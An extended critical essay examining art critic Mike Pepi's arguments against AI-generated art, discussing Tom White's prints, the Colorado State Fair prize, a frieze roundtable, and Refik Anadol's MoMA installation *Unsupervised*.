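# Mike Pepi's critique of AI-generated art

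## 2018: the first argument that a machine cannot be an artist

Mike Pepi is a New York critic who writes about art and technology and has worked in the technology industry. Momus, an online art publication, lists sixteen magazines and websites that have published Pepi's writing, including frieze, Artforum, e-flux and Spike. In the book *Against Platforms*, Pepi (2025) attacks the assumption that digital technologies are neutral tools and argues that they carry an ideology, digital utopianism. On the podcast Tasteland in January 2025, Pepi described digital utopianism as the belief that technology alone will improve society and fix its problems, so everyone else should let it take its course.

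Pepi's criticism of art made by artificial intelligence (AI) predates the book. In *Could There Ever Be an AI Artist?*, an opinion piece that frieze published on 16 July, Pepi (2018) argues that art is an agreement among human beings, so a machine cannot supply it, and that AI cannot be both another tool for artists and the judge of what the picture contains. Pepi also says that nobody asked for machine-made art, and that AI's makers need art more than artists need AI, because creativity is the last proof they need that software can replace human labour.

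### How software makes a picture

The image systems in this dispute all use neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which set how strongly each step affects the next. To train a network to recognise objects, engineers give it photographs that people have already labelled. The network takes in each photograph as a grid of numbers recording the colour of every pixel, and produces a score for each possible label, such as "cello" or "electric fan". The training program measures how far the scores are from the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After enough of these corrections, the network can label photographs that were not in the training set. Nobody writes a rule for what a cello looks like. The network learns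 to use any features of the photographs that tend to occur with the label, whether or not those features are relevant.

In 2018 a common way of generating images was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator scores a mix of generated and real images as real or fake. The program adjusts the discriminator when it is wrong, and adjusts the generator when the discriminator correctly identifies a fake, so that its images are more likely to pass as real. Over many rounds the fakes become hard to tell from real images. In ArtReview, Barry described a variant by Ahmed Elgammal's team whose discriminator compared new images with some 81,000 paintings by 1,100 artists. It tested whether each image passed as art and whether it fitted an established style such as Rococo or Cubism. An image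 succeeded if it passed as art but fitted no style. "Art" here meant resemblance to things people had already labelled art, a limit Pepi's essay emphasises.

Diffusion models, which came later, work differently. Lucas Gelfond explains them in *Machina Lucida*, a 2025 essay in Spike that also criticises Pepi. In training, the program adds varying amounts of random noise, like television static, to real pictures, and the network predicts a slightly cleaner version of each. The program compares the prediction with the actual cleaner picture and corrects the network's weights. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeats the prediction until a picture appears. Because the picture forms in many small steps, a user can steer it, usually with a written description. Many of the text-to-image generators that reached a wide public in 2022 use this method, though Gelfond notes that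 ChatGPT's image generator seems instead to predict small patches from left to right and top to bottom.

### Tom White's prints

Pepi's example in 2018 was *The Treachery of ImageNet*, a series of prints by Tom White, a lecturer in computational design in Wellington, New Zealand. White used neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. The title refers to René Magritte's *The Treachery of Images*, a painting of a pipe captioned "This is not a pipe", and to ImageNet, a database of pictures that engineers use to train and test recognition software. Google's Artists and Machine Intelligence programme supported the project.

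Vincent (2018) explained the method in The Verge, in *What algorithmic art can teach us about artificial intelligence*. White's software, which he calls Perception Engines, takes the photographs used to train recognition networks and reduces them to abstract shapes. It then submits the drawing to a recognition network, altering and resubmitting it until the network labels it as the intended object, such as a fan. One image can take days. Human viewers see mostly lines and blobs. Pepi found the electric fan "fan-like" enough, with its short black strokes and globular blue forms, but thought the prints looked like Kandinsky knockoffs.

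Pepi's case depends a good deal on who decided what in White's prints. Vincent reports that White sets the colours and the thickness of the lines at the start and throws out prints he does not find pleasing. In *Tom White*, a statement on the website AIArtists.org, White writes that neural networks choose the composition, the placement of lines and the colours. The two accounts disagree about colour, though perhaps White supplies a palette and the software picks from it.

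It is fairly clear how the cello print came about, whereas Pepi writes of the fan that the machine built the image and that it is "not exactly clear how". Behind the parallel lines and curves of the cello is a large, confusing shape. White told Vincent that it is there because the training photographs showed cellos with cellists holding them, and the network could not separate the two. White did not plan the cellist, but he can say where it came from, and he kept the print.

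### Tool or arbiter

Pepi's main opponent in the essay is Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led Google's AI group in Seattle and founded the programme that supported White. In *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas (2017) places AI in a line with pigments, the printing press and photography, arguing that artists have always taken up new techniques and somebody has always objected. His main example is an 1839 attack on the daguerreotype, which the critic Walter Benjamin found in a Leipzig newspaper. The newspaper said that no machine could capture God's image and that even wanting to try was blasphemous. Benjamin called this a philistine notion of art, and *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence* applies the word "philistine" to critics who will accuse AI artists of cheating.

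The critics of 1839 were wrong about photography, and many painters adapted to it. Many painters of miniature portraits moved into studio photography and did well. Others found new uses for painting; David Hockney reads cubism as a demonstration of what a photograph could not show. The old masters had also used optical devices. Agüera y Arcas argues that Hans Holbein could not have painted the stretched skull in *The Ambassadors* without tracing from mirrors or lenses. In 2025, Gelfond returned to the comparison with photography, this time to criticize Pepi by name, and quoted a critic who complained in 1897 that the photographer merely "starts a machine and the machine makes the picture for him".

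Pepi answers that if AI is a tool like a brush, the artist makes the choices and takes the credit, and there is no AI artist to talk about. But if the software arranges or edits for reasons the artist does not know, he argues, part of the creative work has moved from the human mind to the machine, and brushes and cameras are no longer good comparisons. White had described his system as "the ultimate arbiter of the content". Pepi argues that nobody can say this and also call AI just another tool.

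Pepi's objection seems right against people who liken AI to earlier inventions but also call it something fundamentally new, as Agüera y Arcas does. In his 2017 essay, he expects some artists to embrace machine intelligence as "a new medium or a partner", and he describes the technology as creating "the very stuff of thought and mind". No one would describe a paintbrush that way. If AI is that new, the history of earlier inventions is a weak guide to how artists and audiences will come to regard it. Pepi made a similar point on Tasteland seven years later. He granted that furniture makers who lost their trade to machines went on to do something else, but argued that AI is different because it is claimed to think.

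The photography comparison also proves less than it may appear to, because photographers won recognition as artists and cameras did not. If AI follows exactly the same course, people who work with it will count as artists and the software will not, which is Pepi's answer to the question in the essay's title.

The dilemma does not work against someone who claims only that AI is a tool, and Pepi comes close to claiming this. He says White's prints are art only because a human author aimed the machine at the look of mid-century abstraction and made hundreds of decisions along the way, which describes an artist using a tool. The comparison with the critics of 1839 and 1897 therefore does not fit this essay, since they denied that a person with a camera could make art at all, and Pepi does not deny that a person with a neural network can.

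Another problem is that control comes in degrees. Agüera y Arcas points out that the software in a phone camera removes noise, sharpens edges and fills in defective pixels according to its engineers' taste. Much of what ends up in the picture is therefore not the photographer's choice, but we still call it the photographer's picture. The critic Celine Nguyen, whom Spike quotes, says that artists who use chance may not author the output but do author the system that produces it. White describes his own contribution in nearly the same terms. For the dilemma to hold, Pepi would have to say at what point on this scale authorship passes from the person to the machine. He never does so in the essay, and it is hard to see how he could without looking at individual works.

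### Art as agreement

The tool argument leaves open whether a machine working by itself could be an artist. Pepi argues that it could not, because he defines art as "little more than institutionalized agreement" to call something art. In his view, works of art have no other property in common, so only the human subjects who do the agreeing unite them. Software can learn which measurable features go with the things people currently call art, but it cannot be one of the people whose agreement makes them art. Pepi concludes that even a sentient AI could not produce art "in any real sense".

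This is a version of the institutional theory of art, which arose in response to objects like Marcel Duchamp's snow shovel and Andy Warhol's Brillo boxes. In *1993 Whitney Biennial*, Danto gives the theory in its crudest form, which is that something is art when a loose group of curators, writers, collectors, dealers and artists decrees that it is.

If a museum hangs a picture that software produced with almost no human direction, and critics and visitors treat it as art, then it is art on Pepi's definition. The machine took no part in the agreement, but neither did the snow shovel. Pepi confuses the people who judge a work with whoever or whatever made it. His definition requires human judges but puts no condition on the maker. Without such a condition, it does not follow that a machine cannot be an artist.

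George Dickie, the philosopher most closely associated with the institutional theory, produced two versions of it that differ on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) describes both. In the 1974 version, a work of art is an artifact on which some person, acting on behalf of the artworld, has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. A curator could confer that status on a generated image. The 1984 version defines an artist as "a person who participates with understanding" in the making of a work, and a work of art as an artifact of a kind created for presentation to an artworld public. Present-day software presumably fails this condition on the maker, while White meets it, so the later theory leads to Pepi's verdict on both. Pepi hints at the condition by writing that a machine can no more make art than understand the concept. But the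 idea that art is agreement does not imply anything about understanding. That is a separate premise, and the argument would have been better if Pepi had started from it.

Even with the repair, the claim about sentient machines looks too strong. A sentient AI might understand what it was doing, and it is at least an open question whether it would count as a person in Dickie's sense. Pepi excludes it by requiring the subjects to be human, but gives no reason for the restriction. The encyclopedia lists the possibility of art by non-human species among the uncontroversial facts about art. Pepi takes what seems a safer line in a later frieze roundtable, *Can Machine Creativity Truly Exist?*, where he says that large language models, the text generators behind products like ChatGPT, are a parlour trick and will never be sentient.

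Many philosophers object to Dickie that the artworld can be wrong about what is art. Pepi can't easily say that a museum is wrong to accept machine art if he holds that art is little more than agreement, because there is then nothing beyond the agreement for the museum to be wrong about. *Solving Wollheim's Dilemma* discusses a related difficulty raised by the philosopher Richard Wollheim. If the artworld has good reasons for its choices, those reasons determine what is art and the institutional definition is superfluous; if it has none, its choices are arbitrary. Pepi's best option is probably to accept that there are reasons and say that they concern what a human being meant by making the thing. That is a respectable theory of art, but it differs from the one in the essay.

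The evidence from 2018 of how institutions assigned credit is mixed. Nature Morte, a gallery in Delhi, gave White's work its first major gallery show that year. Kate Vass Galerie's *Tom White* calls the prints "art by AI, for AI" but names White as the artist. Karthik Kalyanaraman, one of the two curators in Delhi, told Vincent that computers may deserve credit as creative actors and that it would be foolish to withhold it because they lack consciousness. If the artworld decides what art is, Kalyanaraman's view counts. The question mattered more once the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised* (2022). Pepi later described the crowds there in *I encountered the terror of never finding anything*.

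### Who asked for this?

The rest of the essay is about motive. Pepi allows that engineers can perhaps automate the production of beautiful objects, but asks who wanted them to. He argues that the demand came from outside art, and that these collaborations serve to humanise AI.

This is a weak argument about art. Nobody asked for the snow shovel either, and White, who is an artist, evidently wanted to make the prints. He told Vincent he was trying to explain how machine perception works, and an image like the cello, with its stray cellist, shows how partial that perception is. That is closer to criticizing the technology than to advertising it. But White also spoke of freeing the algorithm so that it can "express itself", which is the kind of language Pepi had in mind.

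Pepi's larger claim is that AI needs art more than art needs AI. He describes the business case for AI as the promise that software will do people's work faster, more cheaply and beyond the reach of labour law. Factory work has already been automated, and companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook now want to automate office work. To outperform writers and lawyers, software must demonstrate creativity. People look for creativity in art, so a machine that succeeds at art makes the rest of this automation look inevitable and the profits "unimaginable". In Vincent's summary of the argument, promoting AI creativity is essentially propaganda for corporate interests.

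Pepi has some circumstantial evidence. A Google programme gave White's project attention and money, and the founder of that programme wrote the leading defence of AI art. But Pepi infers the motive from this interest, and cites no company document or statement that connects an art programme to the sale of automation. Engineers may support artists out of curiosity, or because the results teach them something about their own networks. The step from art to office work is also doubtful. A law firm deciding whether to replace its junior lawyers would try the software on contracts, and would learn very little from a print of a fan. Art might still lend AI prestige, which may well help to sell it, but that is a weaker claim than that AI has to conquer art before it can conquer the office.

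Proving the motive would not settle whether the prints are art, either. Popes and bankers paid for much of the art of the Renaissance, and Pepi remarks that every ruling class has relied on an appeal to the aesthetic.

Pepi kept this part of the argument longer than some others. In March 2025 the interview podcast Scratching the Surface (2025) listed among its topics why Silicon Valley needs the art world more than the other way around. The new wording is an improvement because "the art world" names the people whose agreement, by Pepi's definition, turns a thing into art. A technology company can build a machine that produces pictures, but it needs curators and critics to accept them as art, and they can refuse.

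## 2022 and 2023: text-to-image tools, automation and the claim to democratize art

Making Tom White's prints took programming skill, and a single image could take days to compute. By the end of 2022, new text-to-image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion let anyone produce a picture almost at once by typing a description, called a prompt. The networks behind them had learned which visual patterns go with which words by training on captioned pictures.

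The companies collected millions of training pictures from the open web. Roose (2022) pointed out in the New York Times column *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* that artists who put their work online may be unknowingly helping to train their own competitors.

### A blue ribbon in Colorado

The column was about Jason Allen, a game designer who made a picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and entered it in the Colorado State Fair's art competition. Roose reported that it won the blue ribbon for emerging digital artists and a $300 prize.

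Allen spent roughly 80 hours on the entry, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. In a post that appears in Boing Boing's *Jason Allen takes 1st place in digital category at Colorado State Fair* (2022), he says he made hundreds of images with one prompt over many weeks, picked three, enlarged them with another AI program and printed them on canvas. He also used Photoshop to refine "at least 10%" of the winning image, AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* reports. In Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, he says he compiled an encyclopedia of more than 700 living and dead artists and searched for the best combination of them to get the look he wanted.

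Many artists were furious when Allen posted about the win. He had told the fair he used Midjourney, but the judges did not know what it was. A state spokesperson said the entry broke no rules and would have won regardless, according to PC Gamer's *AI artist who won competition says art world is 'in denial'*. One of the judges, Dagny McKinley, calls AI "just one more tool" in CORDIS's *Trending science AI won an art contest*.

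All of this is consistent with Pepi's 2018 essay, because Allen made the choices and the fair gave the ribbon to him rather than to Midjourney. The new difficulty was that someone could now win the competition without painting or writing code.

### A mile wide but an inch deep

Pepi reviewed the year in *Stories We Missed*, an essay frieze published on 31 December 2022. It begins with the earlier craze for NFTs, blockchain records of who owns a digital item. That autumn, Damien Hirst had burned thousands of physical artworks because their buyers preferred to keep the NFTs. Pepi writes that digital utopians thrive when institutions collapse, and that AI arrived just as the crypto boom was ending.

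Pepi also gives a short history of machine-made art, which he traces to the 1960s, when the engineer A. Michael Noll used an IBM computer at Bell Labs to produce "patterns". Neural-network art came about more or less by accident, after engineers ran image-recognition research in reverse and found that the results looked like art. For some years they worked to prove that machines could do something visually interesting, and hardly anyone asked why they should. Pepi repeats his 2018 complaint that nobody asked for AI art, and adds that it spread anyway because people considered it innovative.

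Pepi's harshest charge is that such machines "can only ever remix existing media and data", and that only human beings can make anything truly new. He gives no argument for this in the essay, though he returned to it in *Against Platforms*. One of his illustrations, a Stable Diffusion picture of the actor Danny DeVito as a Gregorian monk, complicates the claim. The software had presumably learned from photographs of DeVito and pictures of monks, but the combination was probably new. If that is only a remix, then so is a lot of commercial illustration by people, and Pepi needs to give a standard of newness that human artists meet and the software does not.

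Pepi writes that Midjourney is interesting for about 25 minutes, and then it is like listening to someone describe their dreams. He calls AI art "a mile wide but an inch deep" and a "terminus". He thinks it excites people because they measure cultural work by whether it can fool a judge, sell, or fascinate a museum audience.

Pepi is right that a shallow picture could win prizes, sell and draw crowds. But if he gives these no weight, it is unclear what evidence could count against his verdict, and he offers little support for it beyond his own boredom. A critic can reasonably report being bored after 25 minutes of typing prompts into Midjourney, but that is weaker evidence of what a person might make in 80 hours. Allen's picture may well be shallow too, but Pepi would have to discuss it to show that, and his essay includes it only as a captioned illustration.

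### Three futures for artists

Pepi describes two ways in which the automation of creative work could end, and then bets on something in between.

In the hopeful version, AI does the culture industry's drudge work, such as low-level illustration for businesses, and painters can no longer pay their bills as commercial illustrators. But the public, fed up with "remix pabulum", comes to revere artists more because only they can offer an alternative.

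Drudge work had been paying for the painting, so more reverence mainly benefits those who can still afford to be artists. Pepi mentions the lost income but doesn't count it against the forecast. He was gloomier a year later, in the discussion that Frieze published as *Can Machine Creativity Truly Exist?* He said "things are going to get bad" in fields where people exchange their labour directly for money, such as graphic design, because the right institutions do not exist to stop it. He blamed capitalism more than the software, and allowed that a communist or humanist AI is possible in theory. The critic Ben Davis, who chaired the discussion, felt "extremely negatively" about AI for similar reasons. As a writer, he already faced demands for faster output under worsening conditions, and he expected AI to make both worse.

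The second future in the 2022 essay is the one Pepi fears. Perhaps automated culture is all that audiences ever wanted, and the distinction between human and machine work will disappear because nobody cares about it. The evidence from the State Fair is mixed. The fair's official position was that the judges would have chosen Allen's picture even if they had understood how he made it, which suggests indifference. The anger online suggests that people do care, but much of it came from artists, whose livelihoods were at stake, and their reaction may not reflect what audiences think.

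Pepi thinks the most likely outcome lies between the two, with artists using AI for one or more steps of their work, "just like they might use any other tool". This can be consistent with his 2018 criticism of people who likened AI to a brush, since he was objecting to those who let the software decide what a picture contains and still called it a tool. An artist who generates a background and paints the rest still makes most of the decisions.

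Yavuz (2026), in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, makes a version of the tool argument that Pepi could probably accept. Yavuz, an artist who works with AI, calls it the latest in a line of inventions that began with the brush. But Yavuz concedes that AI can produce images without purpose or craft, much as a camera on autofocus can take blurry photographs. Artists, Yavuz says, choose how far to control their tools. On this view, whether AI is a tool depends on how a particular artist uses it.

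But Pepi also says that this use of AI creates an "authorial paradox", and that society will need new institutions to deal with it. Photoshop created no such paradox, and AI should not create one either if it really is like any other tool. Pepi had put almost exactly this dilemma to his opponents four years earlier, and it also applies to his own forecast.

### The 2023 roundtable

Pepi and Davis took part in the frieze discussion with the artists Stephanie Dinkins and Christopher Kulendran Thomas and the curator Noam Segal. By then, ChatGPT had shifted the debate from images to text. Pepi dismissed large language models as a parlour trick, blamed venture capital for the hype and said the models would never have true creativity. He told anxious creative workers to discount what the models' makers say, and predicted that "soon we're going to see that we prefer to get things from humans".

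These remarks don't fit well with his essay of the previous December, in which he called the year's tools "significant progress" toward a consumer-ready artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) and worried that audiences might not care who made a work. In the roundtable he gives no reason for his new confidence on either point.

Davis objected that the systems are "very transparently, transcendently creative", more so than 99 per cent of people. Segal asked whether creativity doesn't imply intention. Segal said an AI might produce 100,000 combinations of ideas and one might qualify as a metaphor, but only by chance, whereas people make metaphors out of experience. Davis replied that evolution is a creative process without intention.

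The evolution example shows that, in one sense of the word, a process can be "creative" without intention, since evolution produced the eye without planning it. But we do not call evolution an artist, and Davis was not proposing to. He added that when people receive a creative work, it matters that they perceive some social meaning in it. So Davis can be right that the systems are creative while Pepi is right that they are not artists. Pepi would have done better to grant that they are creative, since his definition of art as institutional agreement does not mention creativity. Instead, he asked whether people were giving machine creativity "a free pass" because it falls outside the humanist tradition, which is a fair question but does not answer Davis's objection.

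Kulendran Thomas was the least troubled. He regards AI programs as tools for making things he could not otherwise make. Parts of his video installation *The Finesse* (2022) re-edit themselves from live social media footage, with narration by a generated celebrity avatar, and he never knows what the avatar will say. He expected that people would soon talk about AI no more than they talk about paintbrushes or camera lenses. *The Finesse* is hard to judge by Pepi's 2018 argument, because Kulendran Thomas calls the software a tool but lets it control what the viewer hears. One could answer that he designed the work and chose to leave the narration open, as artists who work with chance do.

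Segal also compared AI to a paintbrush or camera, but thought it needed a new vocabulary, because its material is data that companies extract from what people do online. Segal saw less reason for anxiety than Davis did. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike at the time, and Segal argued that AI could not fully replace them because it cannot react to context.

Dinkins declined to call AI good or bad, and doubted that large language models would last long before something replaced them. She described herself as a humanist "sliding into the middle" and not a "human supremacist". Pepi agreed that binaries were hard to use here and said, "Clearly, something in the middle is possible," but he never said what the middle position was. He leaves little room for one in the introduction to *Against Platforms*, where he writes that the human and not the machine should be "the primary arbiter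 of our existence", and that people are still at the centre of the world.

### Who gets to make art?

One reply to Pepi's complaint that nobody asked for AI art is that plenty of people want to make pictures but cannot draw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in a 2025 interview. He conceded that image generators must be "a little bit of a bummer" for artists, but said that "the democratization of creating content has been a big net win for society". He argued that cheaper and easier tools let more people contribute, which benefits everyone.

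In *Should AI Democratize Art?*, the philosopher Boyd (2025) quotes Altman and disagrees. Boyd uses basketball to distinguish two meanings of "democratize". Building courts in a neighbourhood that has none gives people a chance that they unfairly lacked. Giving every hopeful a prosthetic so that they can jump like a professional only makes up for a lack of skill, and Boyd sees little reason to want that. Image generators resemble the prosthetic, because most people already have access to a pencil but lack talent or practice. Boyd also argues that a generator replaces the person by making the picture on their behalf, whereas real democratization would lower a barrier.

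The distinction is useful, but Boyd draws it too confidently. People may lack the time and money to practice through no fault of their own. Basketball is also a contest, so one player's prosthetic spoils the game for the others, but a parent who illustrates a story for their children with Midjourney isn't competing with anyone. And whether the software replaces the person depends on how much the person does, as Allen's 80 hours suggest.

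In the roundtable, Segal predicted that each of us would soon have unique artworks from a proprietary AI, and that we would lose our current loose definition of art. Dinkins found this beautiful, saying people would have "agency in their own creativity" and would no longer need "a set of gatekeepers who designate what good art is". But she also expected people to share fewer experiences, and wondered what could replace churches and watching television together. Davis thought endless customization solved the wrong problem, because there is already too much culture and too little community around it. Kulendran Thomas answered that new communities can form as the old audiences break up.

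Pepi does not directly address the democratization claim in either frieze piece, but his 2022 essay suggests an answer. He writes that an AI picture, however impressive, must reach the viewer through a "performance of accreditation" by authorities whom society recognizes. A generator can give everyone the means to produce impressive pictures, but not the museum shows or serious reviews through which, on Pepi's view, a picture becomes art. The software has therefore democratized only the making of pictures, which is much less than its promoters claim.

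Unlike the 2018 argument, the essay also includes a condition on who makes the art. Pepi writes that the institution of art currently "begins and ends with the presence of the human author". That would explain why a museum could accept a snow shovel from Duchamp and refuse a picture that software made by itself. But Pepi presents this condition as a fact about the present, and says that AI art will put pressure on it. If institutions drop the condition, he has no grounds for complaint, just as he had none in 2018.

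The argument is also weak as a reply to Dinkins, who knows that gatekeepers decide what counts as art and argues that we might be better off without them. Pepi needs to show either that gatekeepers do something valuable or that AI will not get rid of them.

He tries the second in the book. In the introduction, he rejects the story that technology is "inherently democratizing and liberating" and warns that whenever information becomes free, "somewhere a new gatekeeper will benefit". His opening example is an Apple advertisement in which a hydraulic press crushes a piano, guitars, paint cans and a classical bust to reveal a very thin iPad. In Pepi's reading, everything people once used to create has collapsed onto a single platform owned by one company. Segal's word "proprietary" makes the same worry relevant to Dinkins. Someone who makes art with a company's model bypasses the curator, but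 the company sets the price and decides which pictures the model won't make.

On Tasteland, Pepi added that putting culture online for free was democratic in intent and also provided the material to train AI. I find this his most telling point against Altman because it raises the question of who lost out in the big net win.

It includes the artists whose work went into the training data, whom Altman omits from his calculation, but it does not show that newcomers gain nothing.

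Tasteland also touched on whether gatekeepers do anything valuable. One of the hosts brought up an example from the book, Kitchen Democracy, a website that let Berkeley residents give their opinions on city business without going to a meeting. It favoured people who had internet access and happened to have heard of it. Pepi concluded that software meant to make something easier can have unintended consequences for the institution it is supposed to help. He did not apply this to art, and it is not obvious how he would, because a council has to reach one decision for everybody, while a city can have any number of artists.

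Pepi wrote about AI again in 2023 for Spike's autumn issue, *Field Guide to AI*. The essay is quoted here from Gelfond's later reply in Spike, which reproduces two sentences. In them Pepi calls the wish of "AI bros" to remove the artist "an initial, if confused, attempt at a new aesthetics", and connects it with the utopian prospect of "cleansing us of the interpretative baggage of history". This suggests he thinks that removing the gatekeepers would also remove the history that lets people interpret a work. But the two sentences concern the promoters' motives and do not answer the claim that more people can now make art. Pepi's newsletter may contain a fuller answer, but its complete archive is open only to paying subscribers, according to Sidestack's *Heavy Machinery*.

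Pepi addresses inevitability more directly. Allen had told artists to go through the stages of grief and accept AI, because "It's not going away." He told Roose, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." In the introduction to *Against Platforms*, Pepi treats this sense of inevitability as a mark of ideology. He accepts that technology improves some areas of life, but thinks people should judge each new use on its merits and don't have to follow every technical advance. He had made the same objection to wanting AI art because it is "innovative."

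Allen and Pepi have similar views of the technology itself. Allen said that the ethics is in the people, not the technology, and Pepi says that his polemic is aimed at the social arrangements around digital tools, not the tools. Allen was probably right that image generators would not go away, but people still have to decide what to do about them. The Colorado State Fair could have banned AI pictures or given them their own category, as Allen expected competitions to do eventually. In 2023 it allowed them but required entrants to disclose their use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

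## 2023 to 2025: the MoMA installation and the chapter in "Against Platforms"

From November 2022 to October 2023, the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York showed *Unsupervised*, by Refik Anadol, an Istanbul-born artist who works in Los Angeles. A 24-by-24-foot screen in the lobby displayed coloured shapes that kept changing without settling into a picture. Anadol made the work by training an image generator on MoMA's collection. Pepi went to see the installation and built an argument about AI in *Against Platforms* around the visit.

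### What Anadol made

Refik Anadol Studio's *Unsupervised* explains that the team trained StyleGAN2 ADA, a GAN developed by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, on subsets of the museum's archive. Such a generator makes similar pictures from similar lists of numbers, so software that moves in small steps from one list to the next makes each picture change gradually into another. The studio wrote its own program for exploring paths between the lists. Input from sensors also influenced the images. According to MoMA's *Unsupervised*, light, movement and sound in the lobby affected them, as did the weather outside.

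Ben Davis, who later chaired the frieze roundtable, sat in front of the screen for two hours. In *An Extremely Intelligent Lava Lamp*, Davis (2023) describes three kinds of sequence. One simulated a thick, surging fluid in colours from the museum's works. Another showed blobby shapes that briefly suggested a face or a landscape, and the third laid a jittery network of lines over similar shapes.

Sources disagree about the size of the training set. The studio's page gives 138,151 as the number of both images and "pieces of metadata". *MoMA's Glorified Lava Lamp* (Saltz, 2023) gives 138,151 as the number of the museum's online records. Gizmodo's *Latest MoMA Exhibit Is an AI-Generated Swirling Hallucination of Other Museum Art* (2022) reports 380,000 images of 180,000 works, while the AI news site ActuIA reports 380,000 images of 138,151 works. The museum probably had 138,151 catalogue records,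 roughly one per work, and 380,000 photographs, since museums often photograph an object several times. The figure of 180,000 works is harder to explain, though the count may have changed after Anadol showed a first version online in 2021. Pepi writes of "billions of data points", which can only be right if he is counting something like pixels.

The screen seems to have drawn on much less than the full archive at any one moment. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio visited in the last days of the show and wrote about it in Cybernetic Forests' *Ideologies of Awe & AI Art at the MoMA* (2023). The software had sorted the archive into clusters of similar-looking pictures, and the cluster in use that day held 606 images.

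That makes MoMA's claim that the model "reimagines the history of modern art and dreams about what might have been" look inflated. Reimagining a history would require some idea of who made the pictures, when and why, and a program that blends a few hundred similar-looking ones has no such idea.

NVIDIA supplied the AI software and computers, and used the show to advertise them. NVIDIA's *MoMA Installation Marks Breakthrough for AI Art* (2022) says AI technologies that had "upended trillion-dollar industries" would get "a formal introduction" at perhaps the world's premier museum of modern art. Pepi had argued in 2018 that AI's makers need art more than artists need AI, but he cited no company document. NVIDIA's announcement would have given him some evidence, since it shows a company using a museum's prestige, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA needed that prestige to sell chips.

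### The painting upstairs

Pepi found the lobby packed and the crowd hushed. He admits to seeing moments of beauty, but the longer he stayed, the emptier the work seemed. He went upstairs to look at Andrew Wyeth's 1948 painting *Christina's World*, in which a woman in a pink dress lies in a field, turned toward a distant barn. Pepi writes that viewers want to know who she is and why she is lying there, and that these questions have answers. Christina was Wyeth's neighbour, a muscular disability had left her unable to walk, and she preferred to crawl around the family's property. Knowing this leads to harder questions, such as what Wyeth wanted to express through the distance between the woman and the barn.

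Pepi thinks this is possible because the painting has a "single referent" and the viewer's thinking "meets an equal, human, creative act". *Unsupervised* showed him thousands of images, but he writes that he "can ask nothing of them".

The comparison changes Pepi's account of the institution of art. In 2018 he treated it as little more than an agreement to call things art, so he could not say that a museum had agreed to the wrong thing. In the book it is "the promise that some, indeed many," of a viewer's questions will find answers. This is a much better account. Wyeth's picture does not show that Christina could not walk. Visitors know it because historians and curators have kept the story and passed it on, which is valuable work for gatekeepers. Pepi can now also say that MoMA was wrong to show *Unsupervised* and then add it to its permanent collection, because the museum could not keep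 that promise about the work.

But one can ask what Anadol meant by *Unsupervised*, as Salvaggio did. He asked what the spidery lines were for and worked out that they show only movement in the image. He noticed that the software turned visitors' movements into bursts like fireworks, and he wondered why Anadol had linked the archive to the building's humidity and not to its history. Pepi himself complains that the algorithm "was programmed to equivocate", and if so, whoever programmed it could tell him why.

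Pepi's argument is stronger when it comes to the details. Wyeth decided how far away to put the barn, but nobody decided that a red line should appear in the corner of Anadol's screen at a given moment, so there is no point in asking what the line means. But the same is true of a lot of art. MoMA owns a collage by Hans Arp in which, according to its title, he arranged the squares by the laws of chance, and the museum's definition of generative art mentions "elements of randomness or chance". Anadol's studio places *Unsupervised* in this tradition when it compares the work with Surrealist experiments in automatism.

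Abstract painting is also a problem for Pepi's test. If a referent is a thing in the world that a picture shows, a Rothko has none, and the work in several of MoMA's galleries would fail. Pepi says he is not demanding realism or a fixed meaning, so perhaps the referent is the human act behind the work. Rothko then passes the test, and so does Arp, who chose to give up control and had reasons for doing so. But Anadol also chose to give up control. Pepi could say that Anadol's reasons are less interesting than Arp's, and he may well be right, but that judgement doesn't depend on Anadol having used a neural network.

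*Christina's World* is also an odd comparison, because it differs from *Unsupervised* in nearly every respect. It is still, realistic and painted by hand, it shows one person, and it comes with a biography. Any of these could explain why Pepi found more to think about in the painting upstairs. He would have learned more about what the machine contributed by comparing Anadol's screen with a large abstract painting, or with another artist's work with AI.

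### Three other critics in the same lobby

Davis, Saltz and Salvaggio all found the installation shallow, and none of them concluded that machines cannot make art.

Davis's main objection is that the work treats art history as a set of visual habits to rearrange. He writes that abstraction means different things in the quilts of Gee's Bend and in Tibetan sand painting, but the software processes only their appearance. He blames the curators more than the software. MoMA had spent decades moving away from the charts of styles drawn up by its first director, Alfred Barr, and then let in something "even flatter". Davis also points out that the museum was receiving 17 per cent of first sales of the related NFTs and 5 per cent of resales, so it had a reason not to examine the work too critically. This is a problem for any theory that relies on the museum's judgement, including the improved one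 in Pepi's book.

Davis contrasts Anadol with Hito Steyerl and Trevor Paglen, who he thinks have treated AI critically and "with great impact". Later in 2023 he told the roundtable that AI systems are transcendently creative. He therefore thought Anadol's use of the technology was vacant but the technology itself was creative, whereas Pepi infers the limits of the technology from the vacancy of the work.

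Jerry Saltz, the art critic of New York magazine, called the work a "smash success" with the public but could predict what it would do next after about 30 seconds. His review compares it to the "Zombie Formalism" of the 2010s, when young painters made abstractions that looked like famous older ones. If painters can produce the same emptiness, the emptiness does not show that a machine was responsible. Saltz does not rule out meaningful art by AI, but he writes that AI will need "its own vision and vocabulary" to make it.

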